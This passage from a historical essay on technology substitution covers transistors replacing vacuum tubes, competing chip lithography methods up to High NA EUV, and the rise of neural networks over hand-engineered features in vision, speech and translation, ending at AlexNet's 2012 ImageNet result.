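These niches were tiny compared with the tube market. Dukat reports that the industry sold 3.6 million transistors in 1955, at an average price of $3.36. Tube sales reached 480 million that year. The next table combines tube figures from *The radio annual* with transistor figures from Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*. Sales are in millions of units, and prices are averages in the dollars of the time.

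| Year | Tubes sold | Tube price | Germanium transistors sold | Germanium price | Silicon transistors sold | Silicon price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 456 | $0.84 | 28 | $1.85 | 1.0 | $17.81 |
| 1959 | 433 | $0.85 | 78 | $1.96 | 4.8 | $14.53 |
| 1961 | 375 | $0.83 | 178 | $1.14 | 13.0 | $7.48 |
| 1962 | 361 | $0.83 | 214 | $0.82 | 26.6 | $4.39 |

The average germanium transistor became as cheap as the average tube in 1962, fourteen years after Bell's announcement. By then, American companies were selling two transistors for every three tubes, and most of that growth had come while transistors were still more expensive. These averages combine very different products, and a transistor that could handle television frequencies or voltages cost far more than the 82-cent average.

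### Customers who would pay more

The American armed forces bought transistors when they offered the least value for money. Army radios broke down in heat and cold and quickly drained heavy batteries, so the military wanted smaller, cooler parts almost regardless of price. By 1953 it was paying for half of Bell's transistor research. Government purchases accounted for 38 percent of American semiconductor sales by value in 1955 and 48 percent in 1960, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*.

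Military buyers also chose silicon, which the consumer market would probably have neglected. Germanium was easier to purify, but Dukat put its practical temperature limit in most circuits at about 150°F, compared with 275°F for silicon. Military buyers therefore used silicon in missiles and aircraft, at prices no radio maker would have paid. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without these buyers, American companies would have developed transistors at about the same pace as European and Japanese companies, which sold mainly to consumer markets and stayed with germanium longer.

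The government was less successful at choosing inventions. It spent $5 million on research into silicon transistors, but the breakthrough came from private work at Texas Instruments, and the next major manufacturing method made obsolete most of the production lines the government had helped pay for. Its orders probably mattered more than its research grants, because they gave companies a reason to keep making an expensive product and learning how to make it better.

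### What ENIAC's tubes could and could not do

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC for the US Army between 1943 and 1945. It was the first large computer to run at electronic speed, without mechanical parts to slow it down, and could add two ten-digit numbers in 200 microseconds. In a 1989 interview in Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*, its co-designer J. Presper Eckert said the last of the electromechanical computers needed 0.3 seconds, or 1,500 times as long.

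Skeptics expected a machine with so many tubes to break down constantly. Eckert knew that tubes tend to fail either early or late in life, so ENIAC's builders used only ones that had already run for a while. They also kept the tubes cooler by running them at about a quarter of the normal voltage, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert*. Eckert remembered a failure about every two days, which the staff could locate within 15 minutes. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* gives a similar figure, one every day or two.

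Weik (1955), in *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems*, lists 17,468 tubes in ENIAC. At one failure every 48 hours, the machine accumulated about 838,000 hours of tube operation per failure:

17,468 × 48 = 838,464

That is 96 years per tube, although no tube would have lasted so long. The figure describes how rarely carefully chosen tubes failed during their good years. In a machine with a million equally reliable tubes, the time between failures would be:

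838,464 / 1,000,000 = 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes

If ENIAC lost a tube every day, a million-tube machine would have lost one every 25 minutes on average. Long calculations would have been hopeless on the larger machine even if ENIAC lost a tube only every 48 hours. If failures are random and independent, the chance of finishing a job of length T without one is exp(−T/M), where M is the average time between failures. With M at 48 hours, ENIAC had an 85 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour job. At the same failure rate per tube, the million-tube machine would have had about one chance in 14,000.

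The calculation may overstate the reliability of tubes. Weik reports that EDVAC, ENIAC's successor, had 3,563 tubes and ran for an average of eight hours without an error. That is one error per 28,500 tube-hours, about thirty times ENIAC's rate of tube failure, although EDVAC's errors could also have come from its thousands of other parts. A million-part computer needs parts that fail about ten thousand times less often than ENIAC's tubes did to run for a year between failures. Power would have been another obstacle. ENIAC consumed 174 kilowatts, or 10 watts per tube, so a million tubes at that rate would have needed 10 megawatts.

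Vacuum tubes were reliable enough for the first large electronic computer, but they were never likely to be reliable enough for one with a million switches. That first computer was running before the transistor was invented, so the transistor's greater potential was no help to an army that wanted artillery tables in the 1940s. Extra care might have allowed tube computers to be a few times larger, but parts with hot filaments could not have been made ten thousand times more reliable.

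### Transistors in computers

Transistors entered computing while they were still unreliable and scarce. The Computer History Museum's *1953* describes a prototype that Manchester University demonstrated in November of that year, with 92 transistors and 550 diodes, simpler semiconductor parts that pass current in only one direction. In 1954 Bell built TRADIC for the US Air Force, with about 700 transistors and more than 10,000 diodes. It ran on less than 100 watts, about what ENIAC used for ten of its vacuum tubes. By 1960, most new computer designs were fully transistorized.

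Computer makers widely agreed that they needed an alternative to the vacuum tube, but not that it would be the transistor. Sperry Rand, which sold the UNIVAC computers, preferred magnetic amplifiers, coils wound on iron or ferrite cores that, like transistors, can switch currents without a filament. In a 1956 press release, it predicted that such devices would make both tubes and transistors obsolete. In 1955, it had won a contract to build a very fast computer for a government laboratory at an estimated cost of $2.85 million. It began with magnetic amplifiers, had to redesign the machine with transistors, and delivered it two years late, in 1960, at a cost of $19 million.

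### Making many transistors at once

Replacing tubes with transistors still left large computers with a problem that engineers called the tyranny of numbers. In the late 1950s, these machines had as many as 200,000 separate components. Workers had to test each one and connect it to the others, and every joint was a possible fault.

The solution came from a cheaper way to make single transistors. In 1958 Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor, a new California company, invented the planar process. Workers grow a layer of silicon dioxide on a thin silicon wafer, open small windows in it, and let traces of other elements seep into the silicon underneath. These steps make many flat transistors at once, and the remaining oxide protects them from contamination.

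Hoerni's colleague Robert Noyce realized in early 1959 that the same steps could make a whole circuit, including the connections. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had built a working integrated circuit the previous summer, but had assembled its parts by hand. In Noyce's version, adding another transistor required no extra assembly.

This changed what determined the cost of a transistor:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a wafer / number of working transistors on it

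Langlois and Steinmueller report that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 10 to 4,000 in the industry's first decade and to more than 500,000 in its second, while the average cost of processing a chip hardly changed. The processing cost per transistor therefore fell roughly 400-fold in the first decade alone. Most of the gain depended on further miniaturization.

None of this was visible in comparisons made when the transistor was new. In a 1953 editorial that was bold for its time, Gernsback predicted that transistors would become cheaper than tubes and that people would carry matchbox-sized radios, but he still imagined transistors as separate parts in familiar kinds of equipment. Dukat wrote in 1956 that silicon transistors would always cost more than germanium ones unless someone found a cheap way to purify silicon, and that home electronics would make little use of them.

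Silicon transistors were still more expensive than germanium ones in 1965, at 86 cents against 50. But their price had fallen by 95 percent in eight years, compared with 73 percent for germanium, and their annual sales had risen from 1 million to 275 million. Germanium had less room to improve because it was unsuitable for the planar process.

Vacuum tubes could not follow transistors into integrated circuits, because each tube needed a heated cathode and a mechanical structure inside a vacuum. The U.S. Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971) describes how manufacturers stamped metal parts, wound fine wire into grids, welded the connections, sealed the glass and pumped out the air. Machines did much of this for popular types, but some steps were hard to automate. Manufacturers could put two or three sets of electrodes in one bulb, but they had no way to print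 thousands at once, and the heat from thousands of cathodes would have been unmanageable in such a small space.

### The nuvistor and color television

Tube makers tried to improve their product. In 1959 RCA, the largest of them, demonstrated the nuvistor, a thimble-sized tube with a shell of metal, or metal and ceramic, instead of glass. Electronics World's *Tiny Vacuum Tube Rivals Transistor* (1959) reported that it kept working in a furnace at 660°F, in liquid nitrogen at −320°F, and while engineers repeatedly dropped it onto a metal block. An experimental television tuner with nuvistors was a third smaller than usual and ran on a fraction of the normal voltage. RCA planned limited production for 1960.

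The nuvistor improved on earlier vacuum tubes in response to the transistor, and it is a better example of the "sailing ship effect" than most improvements to sailing ships are. It could compete with the individual transistors of 1959, but not with the chip. RCA expected nuvistors to last tens or even hundreds of thousands of hours, but a computer with a million of them, each lasting 100,000 hours, would still have needed a replacement every six minutes on average.

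Tubes lasted longer in television, because it demanded high frequencies and voltages that transistors handled badly. American manufacturers bought only $0.3 million worth of transistors for televisions in 1963, out of total transistor sales of about $252 million. At the end of 1965, the makers of color sets were worried about obsolescence even though demand exceeded their capacity by 30 percent (Gomolak, 1965, *Anxiety Amid Affluence*). J. E. Brown, Zenith's head of engineering, warned that transistors would make the picture worse. He said no transistor on the market was as good as a tube at stopping a strong station from interfering with the one the viewer had chosen.

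Brown's argument had some merit. Zelazo, an engineer at the rival company Muntz, said the word "transistor" alone would let manufacturers charge $30 more, which suggests that fashion was part of the pressure to switch. Most companies also agreed that transistors could not yet replace tubes in the circuits that steered the picture tube's beam and had to handle 25,000 volts. The one experimental transistor that could do it alone cost $100.

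But Oak Electronetics, the largest supplier of television tuners, had already built more than 100,000 color tuners with transistors and considered them competitive with tubes in performance and price. Admiral's new set, which kept tubes only for the high-voltage circuits, used 160 watts instead of 265. Zenith itself was planning to sell sets with both tubes and transistors the following year. Brown's objection applied only to certain circuits at the time, and a company that relied on it for long would have been left with an outdated product.

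Sales of replacement tubes also slowed the decline and kept tube makers in business longer. Americans owned about 200 million radios and televisions in 1962, most of which needed new tubes from time to time as old ones failed. Between 1955 and 1962, sales of tubes for new equipment fell by a third, from 289 million to 190 million, but replacement sales fell only from 151 million to 134 million.

This delay would have misled anyone who extrapolated from the early figures. The ratio of transistors to tubes sold grew by about 89 percent a year between 1955 and 1962, faster than in any of the steelmaking takeovers. Had that growth continued, Americans would have bought about 110 transistors for every tube in 1970. According to the Tariff Commission, they bought 665 million transistors and 219 million tubes, or about three to one. Part of the gap arises because these figures don't count the individual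 transistors on a chip. But television also kept tubes in demand. American companies shipped as many tubes in 1966 as in 1962. Shipments then fell quickly, from 361 million in 1966 to 185 million in 1970.

### What became of the tube makers

The tube makers had ample opportunity to make transistors. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents widely in the early 1950s and held courses for engineers from other companies. It was facing an antitrust suit and, as a telephone company, stood to gain from anyone's improvements. Burgess (2008) recounts in *RCA Transistor History* that after Bell announced its result, an RCA researcher needed only a day to reproduce it. RCA was selling transistors by 1953.

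At first the established companies did well. Five of the ten leading American makers of transistors for sale in 1955 were tube makers: Philco, Sylvania, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse. In 1959, eight tube makers and AT&T's manufacturing arm received 78 percent of government money for semiconductor research but made only 37 percent of semiconductor sales, according to figures by the economist John Tilton that Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce. Newer entrants made the rest. By 1965 the three leaders were Texas Instruments, Motorola and Fairchild. By 1975 RCA was the only old tube maker among the top ten sellers of integrated circuits.

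Langlois and Steinmueller attribute this mainly to how much attention companies gave semiconductors. Semiconductors dominated company strategy at Texas Instruments or Fairchild, while at a large electrical company they were a small division with little autonomy. Japan's tube makers offer some support for the idea that a large existing business was a handicap. They were much smaller than the American ones, had less to lose, and moved into transistors with less hesitation, helped by a booming export trade in portable radios.

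The transistor's success was much more secure than that of any company selling it. Time's *Transistor Transition* reported in the late 1950s that of 81 companies that had entered the semiconductor business, 50 had given up or were slipping fast. Hughes and Transitron, the two leaders in 1955, had both dropped off the list of leading companies by 1975.

The change could end the careers of workers who knew only tubes. When RCA decided to close its Cincinnati tube plant, the employees' union asked for federal aid, arguing that tariff cuts had let in competing imports. The Tariff Commission rejected the request in May 1971. Commissioner George Moore agreed that imports had contributed to the closure, but he also blamed a weak economy, a long strike and transistors, which had been replacing tubes for a decade. About seven large American producers of receiving tubes remained.

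Tubes survived where their heat and bulk mattered less than the power they could handle, as in some high-power radio transmitters. The magnetron, a tube that wartime engineers developed for radar, still heats food in most microwave ovens, and many guitarists prefer the sound of tube amplifiers. *NAICS 334411*, an industry profile, lists 28 leading American companies in electron-tube manufacturing in 2008, with total sales of $1.8 billion, though that category also includes television picture tubes.

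## Chip lithography: rivals that never displaced optical methods, and one that did

Lithography is the step that prints transistors onto a chip, and manufacturers have made chips better and cheaper mainly by printing smaller transistors. Every new lithography technology that went on sale between 1972 and 2009 could print finer detail than the established one from the start. Some took over within about three years, others needed a decade, and three never took over. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which arrived later, took over the finest layers of the most advanced chips after about three decades of development.

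### How a circuit gets printed

A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine then shines light onto the wafer through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. In most machines, a lens shrinks the image. A developing chemical washes away the exposed resist, and another chemical etches the bare areas while the remaining resist protects the rest. The chipmaker then strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer, which has to line up precisely with the ones below. Chips of the early 1990s could need twenty of these rounds.

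Resolution is the width of the smallest feature a machine can print, so a lower number is better. It follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k1 depends mostly on the mask, the resist and the chipmaker's control of the process. It cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines printed in one exposure, and 0.3 is demanding but practical. With k1 at 0.3 and the numerical apertures of the best machines of each kind, the formula gives:

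| Technology | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Resolution (nm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 193 nm, dry | 193 | 0.93 | 62 |
| 193 nm, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |

An immersion machine keeps a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water lets the lens focus a wider range of rays, which raises its numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than the 193 nm light used in immersion machines, but EUV's resolution is only 3.5 times better because it needs mirrors instead of lenses, and their numerical aperture is about a quarter as large.

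### Ten challengers with better resolution

Adner and Kapoor studied all ten challengers that reached the market from 1972 to 2009. They interviewed 32 industry experts, most with more than 20 years of experience, and collected sales figures and specifications for the machines. They measured the pace of each takeover as the time from the challenger's first commercial sale to the year its market share passed the incumbent's.

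Each of the ten challengers already had finer resolution than the incumbent when it went on sale. If users switched as soon as a new technology outperformed the old one, as Foster expected, all ten takeovers should have been quick. Demand does not explain the differences in speed either, since the makers of processors and memory chips, who gained most from finer printing, accounted for 60 to 75 percent of the industry's capital spending every year from 1981 to 1998.

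Adner and Kapoor explain the pace of substitution by how many new complements the challenger needed and how much further the incumbent could be improved. The complements here are the mask and the resist, which the chipmaker has to supply alongside the machine. To estimate how much work these needed, Adner and Kapoor counted articles in a trade journal about mask and resist problems for each new technology. They estimated the incumbent's room for improvement by comparing its best machine when the challenger launched with the best one sold afterwards.

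| Work needed on masks and resists | Room to extend the incumbent | Challengers | Time to dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little | Little | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Little | Much | I-line | 7 years |
| Much | Much | 248 nm, 193 nm dry, 157 nm | More than 11 years on average; 157 nm never |
| Much | Little | Electron-beam, X-ray | Never |

The earliest machines in this series of quick takeovers had no lens, so engineers had no numerical aperture to improve. Contact printing pressed the mask against the wafer, and proximity printing left a small gap. Projection machines used mirrors to cast a full-size image, but their numerical aperture was very hard to raise above 0.167, and the mask needed details as small as those on the chip. G-line machines, which used 436 nm light from a mercury lamp, had lenses that shrank the image. They could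 reuse existing resists and quickly replaced projection.

I-line machines used a different wavelength, 365 nm, from the same kind of lamp as G-line machines, and they too could use existing masks and resists. But G-line lenses kept getting larger for six years after the I-line launch, so chipmakers could buy a better version of a machine they already knew. I-line gained a large share only when those improvements stopped.

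The 248 nm machines were also delayed by the lack of a suitable resist. They first sold in 1988, but their light was weak and existing resists responded poorly to it. Chemists eventually developed chemically amplified resists, in which light releases a little acid that sets off many further reactions. Conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number of papers fell. Meanwhile, phase-shift masks had allowed I-line machines to print 350 nm features instead of 500 nm ones. These masks sharpen the image by making light from neighboring openings cancel out in the gap between them. The 248 nm machines took eleven years to become dominant.

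The 157 nm machines faced the same two obstacles and never overcame them. They needed new masks and resists, whereas immersion machines could reuse those of the dry 193 nm machines. Water shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to about 134 nm, so immersion also gave a shorter effective wavelength than the 157 nm machines that were supposed to succeed 193 nm. Immersion launched in 2005 and took over quickly.

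Electron-beam and X-ray machines, launched in 1976 and 1978, competed with projection when projection had little room to improve. Adner and Kapoor expected a long wait in such cases, followed by a sudden takeover once the masks and resists were ready. That never happened, because G-line arrived first. They take G-line's rapid success as a sign that projection had been weak all along and had survived only because its rivals were not ready. That is plausible, but none of the ten cases is an example of the sudden takeover they expected.

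Ten cases sorted into four groups would be weak evidence for any theory, and the measure of extension has a further problem. It records how much the incumbent improved after the challenger appeared, but that improvement may be partly a result of the delay it is supposed to explain. If a bad resist holds up a challenger, the incumbent's makers have more time and more reason to improve their machines. In the 248 nm case, the extension and the delay probably each contributed to the other.

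### The limit of optical lithography

A forecaster using this framework would need to know in advance how far the incumbent could improve. Lithography experts tried to work that out and were wrong for years. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and reconstructed the calculation behind a late-1970s forecast that put the limit of optical lithography at about 1.4 microns (1,400 nm).

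The calculation started from depth of focus, the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chipmakers then wanted a depth of focus at least three times the resolution. With k1 at 1 and k2 at 0.5, the values of the time, the largest acceptable numerical aperture follows from setting one equal to three times the other:

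0.5 × wavelength / NA² = 3 × wavelength / NA

NA = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167

The shortest practical wavelength for optical lithography seemed to be about 240 nm. Dividing that by a numerical aperture of 0.167 gives a minimum feature size of 1,440 nm. The mirrors in projection machines happened to have the same aperture, which must have made 0.167 look like a solid figure. Experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

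The arithmetic was right, but three of the inputs changed. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the business in the early 1980s and learned to build much larger lenses. Chipmakers got better at keeping wafers flat and in position, until they could manage with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. Better resists and process control lowered k1 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Keeping the wavelength at 240 nm shows how much this mattered:

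| Assumptions | Numerical aperture | k1 | Limit (nm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1,440 |
| Larger lenses, less depth of focus | 0.5 | 1.0 | 480 |
| The same, with k1 as in factories | 0.5 | 0.8 | 384 |
| The same, with k1 as in laboratories | 0.5 | 0.5 | 240 |

Henderson argues that the experts mistook what lenses, resists and customers could do at the time for physical limits. After years of small improvements to one design, people in the industry had stopped noticing that these were assumptions. She adds that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the change neatly as the result of a limit that anyone could have calculated.

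Her own paper contains a later example. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to around 200 nm, which implied a replacement within three or four years at the rate of progress then. Immersion machines have since used ultraviolet light to print features of about 40 nm, a fifth of that limit and less than a thirtieth of the one from the late 1970s. The limit of optical lithography was much harder to know than the formula suggested, even for people who built the machines.

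The threat from X-ray lithography may have spurred some of this progress, as steam is supposed to have improved sailing ships. But the larger lenses came from new companies competing to sell optical machines, and those companies would have wanted better lenses anyway.

### Why X-rays and electron beams failed

X-rays have wavelengths short enough to print very fine features, but the masks were hard to make. X-rays pass straight through the masks that optical machines use, so engineers had to find new materials. They also had no lens to shrink the image, so the mask had to be the same size as the pattern it printed, with every detail as fine as on the finished chip. An optical mask could be five times that size. X-ray masks were also fragile, and strong X-ray sources were extremely expensive. Henderson reports that IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on the technology.

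Electron beams were too slow for printing wafers, because a single beam draws the pattern point by point, while light prints a whole area at once. A wafer 300 mm across contains about 177 trillion squares measuring 20 nm on a side. A beam that could draw a billion of them every second would take 49 hours to cover one layer of one wafer. A modern optical machine takes well under a minute. Speed matters much less for a mask, which a chipmaker makes once and uses many times, and electron beams became the standard way to make the masks that optical machines use.

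In explaining why X-ray lithography failed, Henderson stresses the progress of optical machines. The first X-ray machines aimed at features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which optical machines then reached, and by 1994 an X-ray machine would have had to print at about 0.1 micron to be worth buying. Adner and Kapoor put more of the blame on X-ray's unfinished masks and resists, because projection, the incumbent technology it actually faced, barely improved.

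Much of this disagreement comes from how they define the incumbent. Henderson treats optical lithography as one technology that kept improving. Adner and Kapoor divide it into eight generations, so they count the move from projection to G-line as the arrival of another challenger, while Henderson counts it as an extension of the incumbent. Henderson's definition seems more useful to a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, because any optical machine that was good enough would make the investment pointless. Adner and Kapoor's division is better for explaining why one optical machine replaced another in three years and the next took seven. It also makes it easier to see that X-ray lithography had a real opportunity in the late 1970s but was not ready to take it.

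### EUV

EUV grew out of research on X-ray lithography, and its developers at first called it soft X-ray projection. Hiroo Kinoshita and colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first images in 1986. Curved mirrors could shrink the image as lenses do, so their approach did not need full-size masks.

But it created other problems. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole machine has to work in a vacuum, and even the mask has to be a mirror. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light. After eleven reflections, counting the mask, about 2 percent is left:

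0.7¹¹ = 0.02

The source therefore has to be very bright, or each exposure takes too long. Engineers settled on firing a powerful laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce a plasma that gives off the right light. ASML, the Dutch company that developed the machines, shipped its first pre-production model in 2010, but making the source bright and reliable enough for a factory took most of another decade.

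Adner and Kapoor's framework places EUV in the slowest group, which fits what happened. EUV needed new masks and resists, and immersion could still be extended. But the framework counts only masks and resists as obstacles for the challenger, so it leaves out the light source, which is part of the machine. It also measures performance by resolution, though slowness held back both EUV and electron beams. Someone who applied it strictly would have predicted a long delay for EUV but missed one of the main reasons.

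Immersion's most important extension was multiple patterning. An immersion machine can print lines about 80 nm apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. Printing a second set of lines in the gaps reduces the spacing to 40 nm. The Rayleigh criterion still limits each exposure, but not the finished pattern. Multiple patterning requires extra masks and more time, and it creates more chances for the layers to be misaligned.

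TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for many others, used immersion lithography to mass-produce 7 nm chips in 2018. ("7 nm" is a label for a generation of chips, not the size of any part.) EUV entered mass production around 2019, at TSMC and Samsung, so immersion reached 7 nm first, although EUV was better for later generations. Chinese companies, which cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, have since made 7 nm chips with immersion too.

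EUV now brings in most of the money at the leading edge. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) describes ASML as the only company selling EUV machines commercially. These machines made up €3.6 billion of ASML's €5.4 billion in new orders in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025). EUV is less widespread than that share suggests, because an EUV machine costs far more than an older one and other companies also sell the older kind. Chipmakers still use deep-ultraviolet machines (248 and 193 nm) for the coarser layers of even the most advanced chips.

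A year later, demand for AI chips had pushed ASML's quarterly sales to a record €11.7 billion, and Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported that the company could not meet all its orders. ASML sold 17 EUV systems that quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), and EUV revenue may grow by 45 percent over the year. Sales of the older deep-ultraviolet machines were also still rising substantially, seven years after EUV entered mass production.

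### The next generation of EUV

EUV's successor, High NA EUV, uses the same 13.5 nm light but raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which improves the resolution from the 12 nm in the earlier table to about 7 nm. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship processors made in high volume with High NA machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel uses the machines for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors, but it has also approved those layers for production on ordinary EUV machines, so it does not yet depend on the finer resolution.

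The main obstacle to High NA EUV is now cost. Ten systems were running at four customers in September, and Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption depends less on the optics than on whether chipmakers can justify the expense. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that each machine costs about $400 million, which TSMC considers too expensive for near-term use. TSMC can wait because ordinary EUV machines, like the immersion machines before them, can print finer patterns with extra exposures.

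High NA EUV also lacks a complementary technology, larger masks. Its optics shrink the mask's image more in one direction than in the other, so each exposure with a standard-size mask covers only half the usual area. Larger masks would fix this, but the equipment that makes, inspects and handles masks would also have to change. ASML is aiming for High NA EUV with larger masks in 2033 and expects a 40 percent gain in productivity, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

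## Deep learning over hand-engineered features in vision, speech and translation

Between about 2009 and 2016, neural networks displaced the leading methods of recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text. Researchers in all three fields already published scores on shared tests, so this takeover is better documented than those of steamships or transistors. It is also a weaker example of a late start. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and one was reading bank checks before anyone had published the image features that such networks later replaced. They matured late because they needed data and computing power that did not yet exist.

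### What people designed and what computers learned

Image-recognition systems in 2010 worked in stages, and the first stage computed hand-engineered features, meaning measurements that people had designed. The best-known design was SIFT, which David Lowe published in 1999. SIFT takes a small patch of an image, divides it into a 4-by-4 grid, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. The resulting 128 numbers (4 × 4 × 8) stay nearly the same when the picture gets brighter or the object turns slightly. HOG, from 2005, applies a similar idea to a regular grid covering a whole object, such as a pedestrian.

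The system then summarized thousands of these measurements and passed the summary to a classifier, which learned from labeled examples to match summaries with labels such as "cat" and "dog". Only the classifier learned to tell objects apart. If the measurements missed a difference between two breeds of dog, training on more photographs could not recover it.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar division of labor in speech recognizers. Software cut the sound into short frames and reduced each one to a few dozen numbers, chosen to preserve the differences between speech sounds. A hidden Markov model represented each speech sound as a chain of states with a probability of moving from one to the next, so the same chain could match fast and slow speakers. A Gaussian mixture model estimated how well a frame fitted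 each state by treating the state's frames as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions. A separate model of word sequences helped choose between words that sound alike.

Translation systems already learned more from data. They were trained on parallel text, which is documents paired with their translations. Software worked out which words corresponded in each pair of sentences, counted how often each phrase in one language lined up with each phrase in the other, and stored the results in a phrase table. To translate a sentence, the system searched for the phrases and word order with the best total score, which combined the phrase probabilities, the fluency of the result and a penalty for moving words around. The numbers came from data, but people had decided to translate phrase by phrase and had chosen which scores to include.

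A neural network also learns the intermediate steps. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Training adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce errors on the final task. The first layer of an image network usually learns to detect edges, much as SIFT does, while later layers detect combinations that nobody specified. More examples can therefore improve the measurements as well as the decision based on them, which raises the accuracy the system can reach.

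### From the perceptron to bank checks

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It had one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, it switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Rosenblatt had a simple rule for correcting the weights after each mistake. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what such machines cannot compute. The simplest example is a unit that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has to stay off when both are 0, so b cannot be positive. It has to switch on for either input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive too. The unit therefore also switches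 on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

A second layer of units solves this problem, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train it, because it gave no way to tell how much each hidden unit had contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does that. It uses the chain rule of calculus to work backward from the error E at the output, layer by layer, and find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces it:

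new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Several people had found versions of the method before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

Yann LeCun put convolutional networks to commercial use at Bell Labs. These networks slide the same small detectors across the whole image, so a network that learns to recognize a pen stroke in one corner can recognize it anywhere. In the mid-1990s, banks began using one to read the amounts on checks. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton wrote in a 2015 review that it was reading more than a tenth of American checks by the end of the 1990s.

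Reading checks suited neural networks because the images were small, there were only ten digits to tell apart, and a machine could pass doubtful checks to a person. But even here, neural networks had little advantage in accuracy. In tests on handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues published in 1998, a convolutional network and the best version of a support vector machine each got 0.8 percent wrong. The support vector machine, another type of classifier, was also easier to train and had a tidier mathematical theory. Most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks over the next few years.

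Speech researchers had a similar experience. Hinton and colleagues recall that networks with a single hidden layer had some success around 1990, but did not outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. For two decades, the networks' main practical use was to supply extra features to the Gaussian systems.

### Data and processors arrive

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton attribute the disappointing results of neural networks in the 1980s to a shortage of labeled data and computing power. Both shortages ended for reasons that had little to do with neural networks.

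The data came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009 and which grew to about 15 million labeled photographs. They paid thousands of people over the internet to check the labels. PASCAL VOC, a leading test of object recognition at the time, had 20 categories and about 11,500 training images in its last edition. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, had 1,000 categories and 1.2 million training images.

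Graphics processors were developed for video games. They do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which suits both drawing a scene and multiplying the large tables of weights in a neural network. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released tools that made them much easier to program for other purposes. Hinton and colleagues found that using the processors sped up training by a factor of 10 to 100. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest took about six days to train on two of them, so at those ratios it would have needed from two months to a year and a half without them. Gamers had paid for the hardware's development, much as the American armed forces had paid for early silicon transistors.

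Researchers didn't need graphics processors to discover two of the improvements that arrived late, though. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's curve as it passes back through each layer. The usual S-shaped curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so seven layers could shrink the signal by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, unless the weights made up for it. The 2012 network used units whose slope is exactly 1 whenever they are switched on. Hinton and colleagues also report that deep networks train quite well from random starting weights if researchers choose the scale of those weights carefully. If more people had worked on neural networks in the 1990s, the takeover might have come a few years sooner, although large networks would still have had to wait for the data.

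### ImageNet, 2012

An ImageNet entry could make five guesses about each photograph, and it was counted wrong if none of them matched the label. The winning entries in 2010 and 2011 used hand-engineered features and had error rates of 28.2 and 25.8 percent. In 2012 the best entry of that kind had an error rate of 26.2 percent. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, achieved 15.3 percent that year with the network now known as AlexNet.

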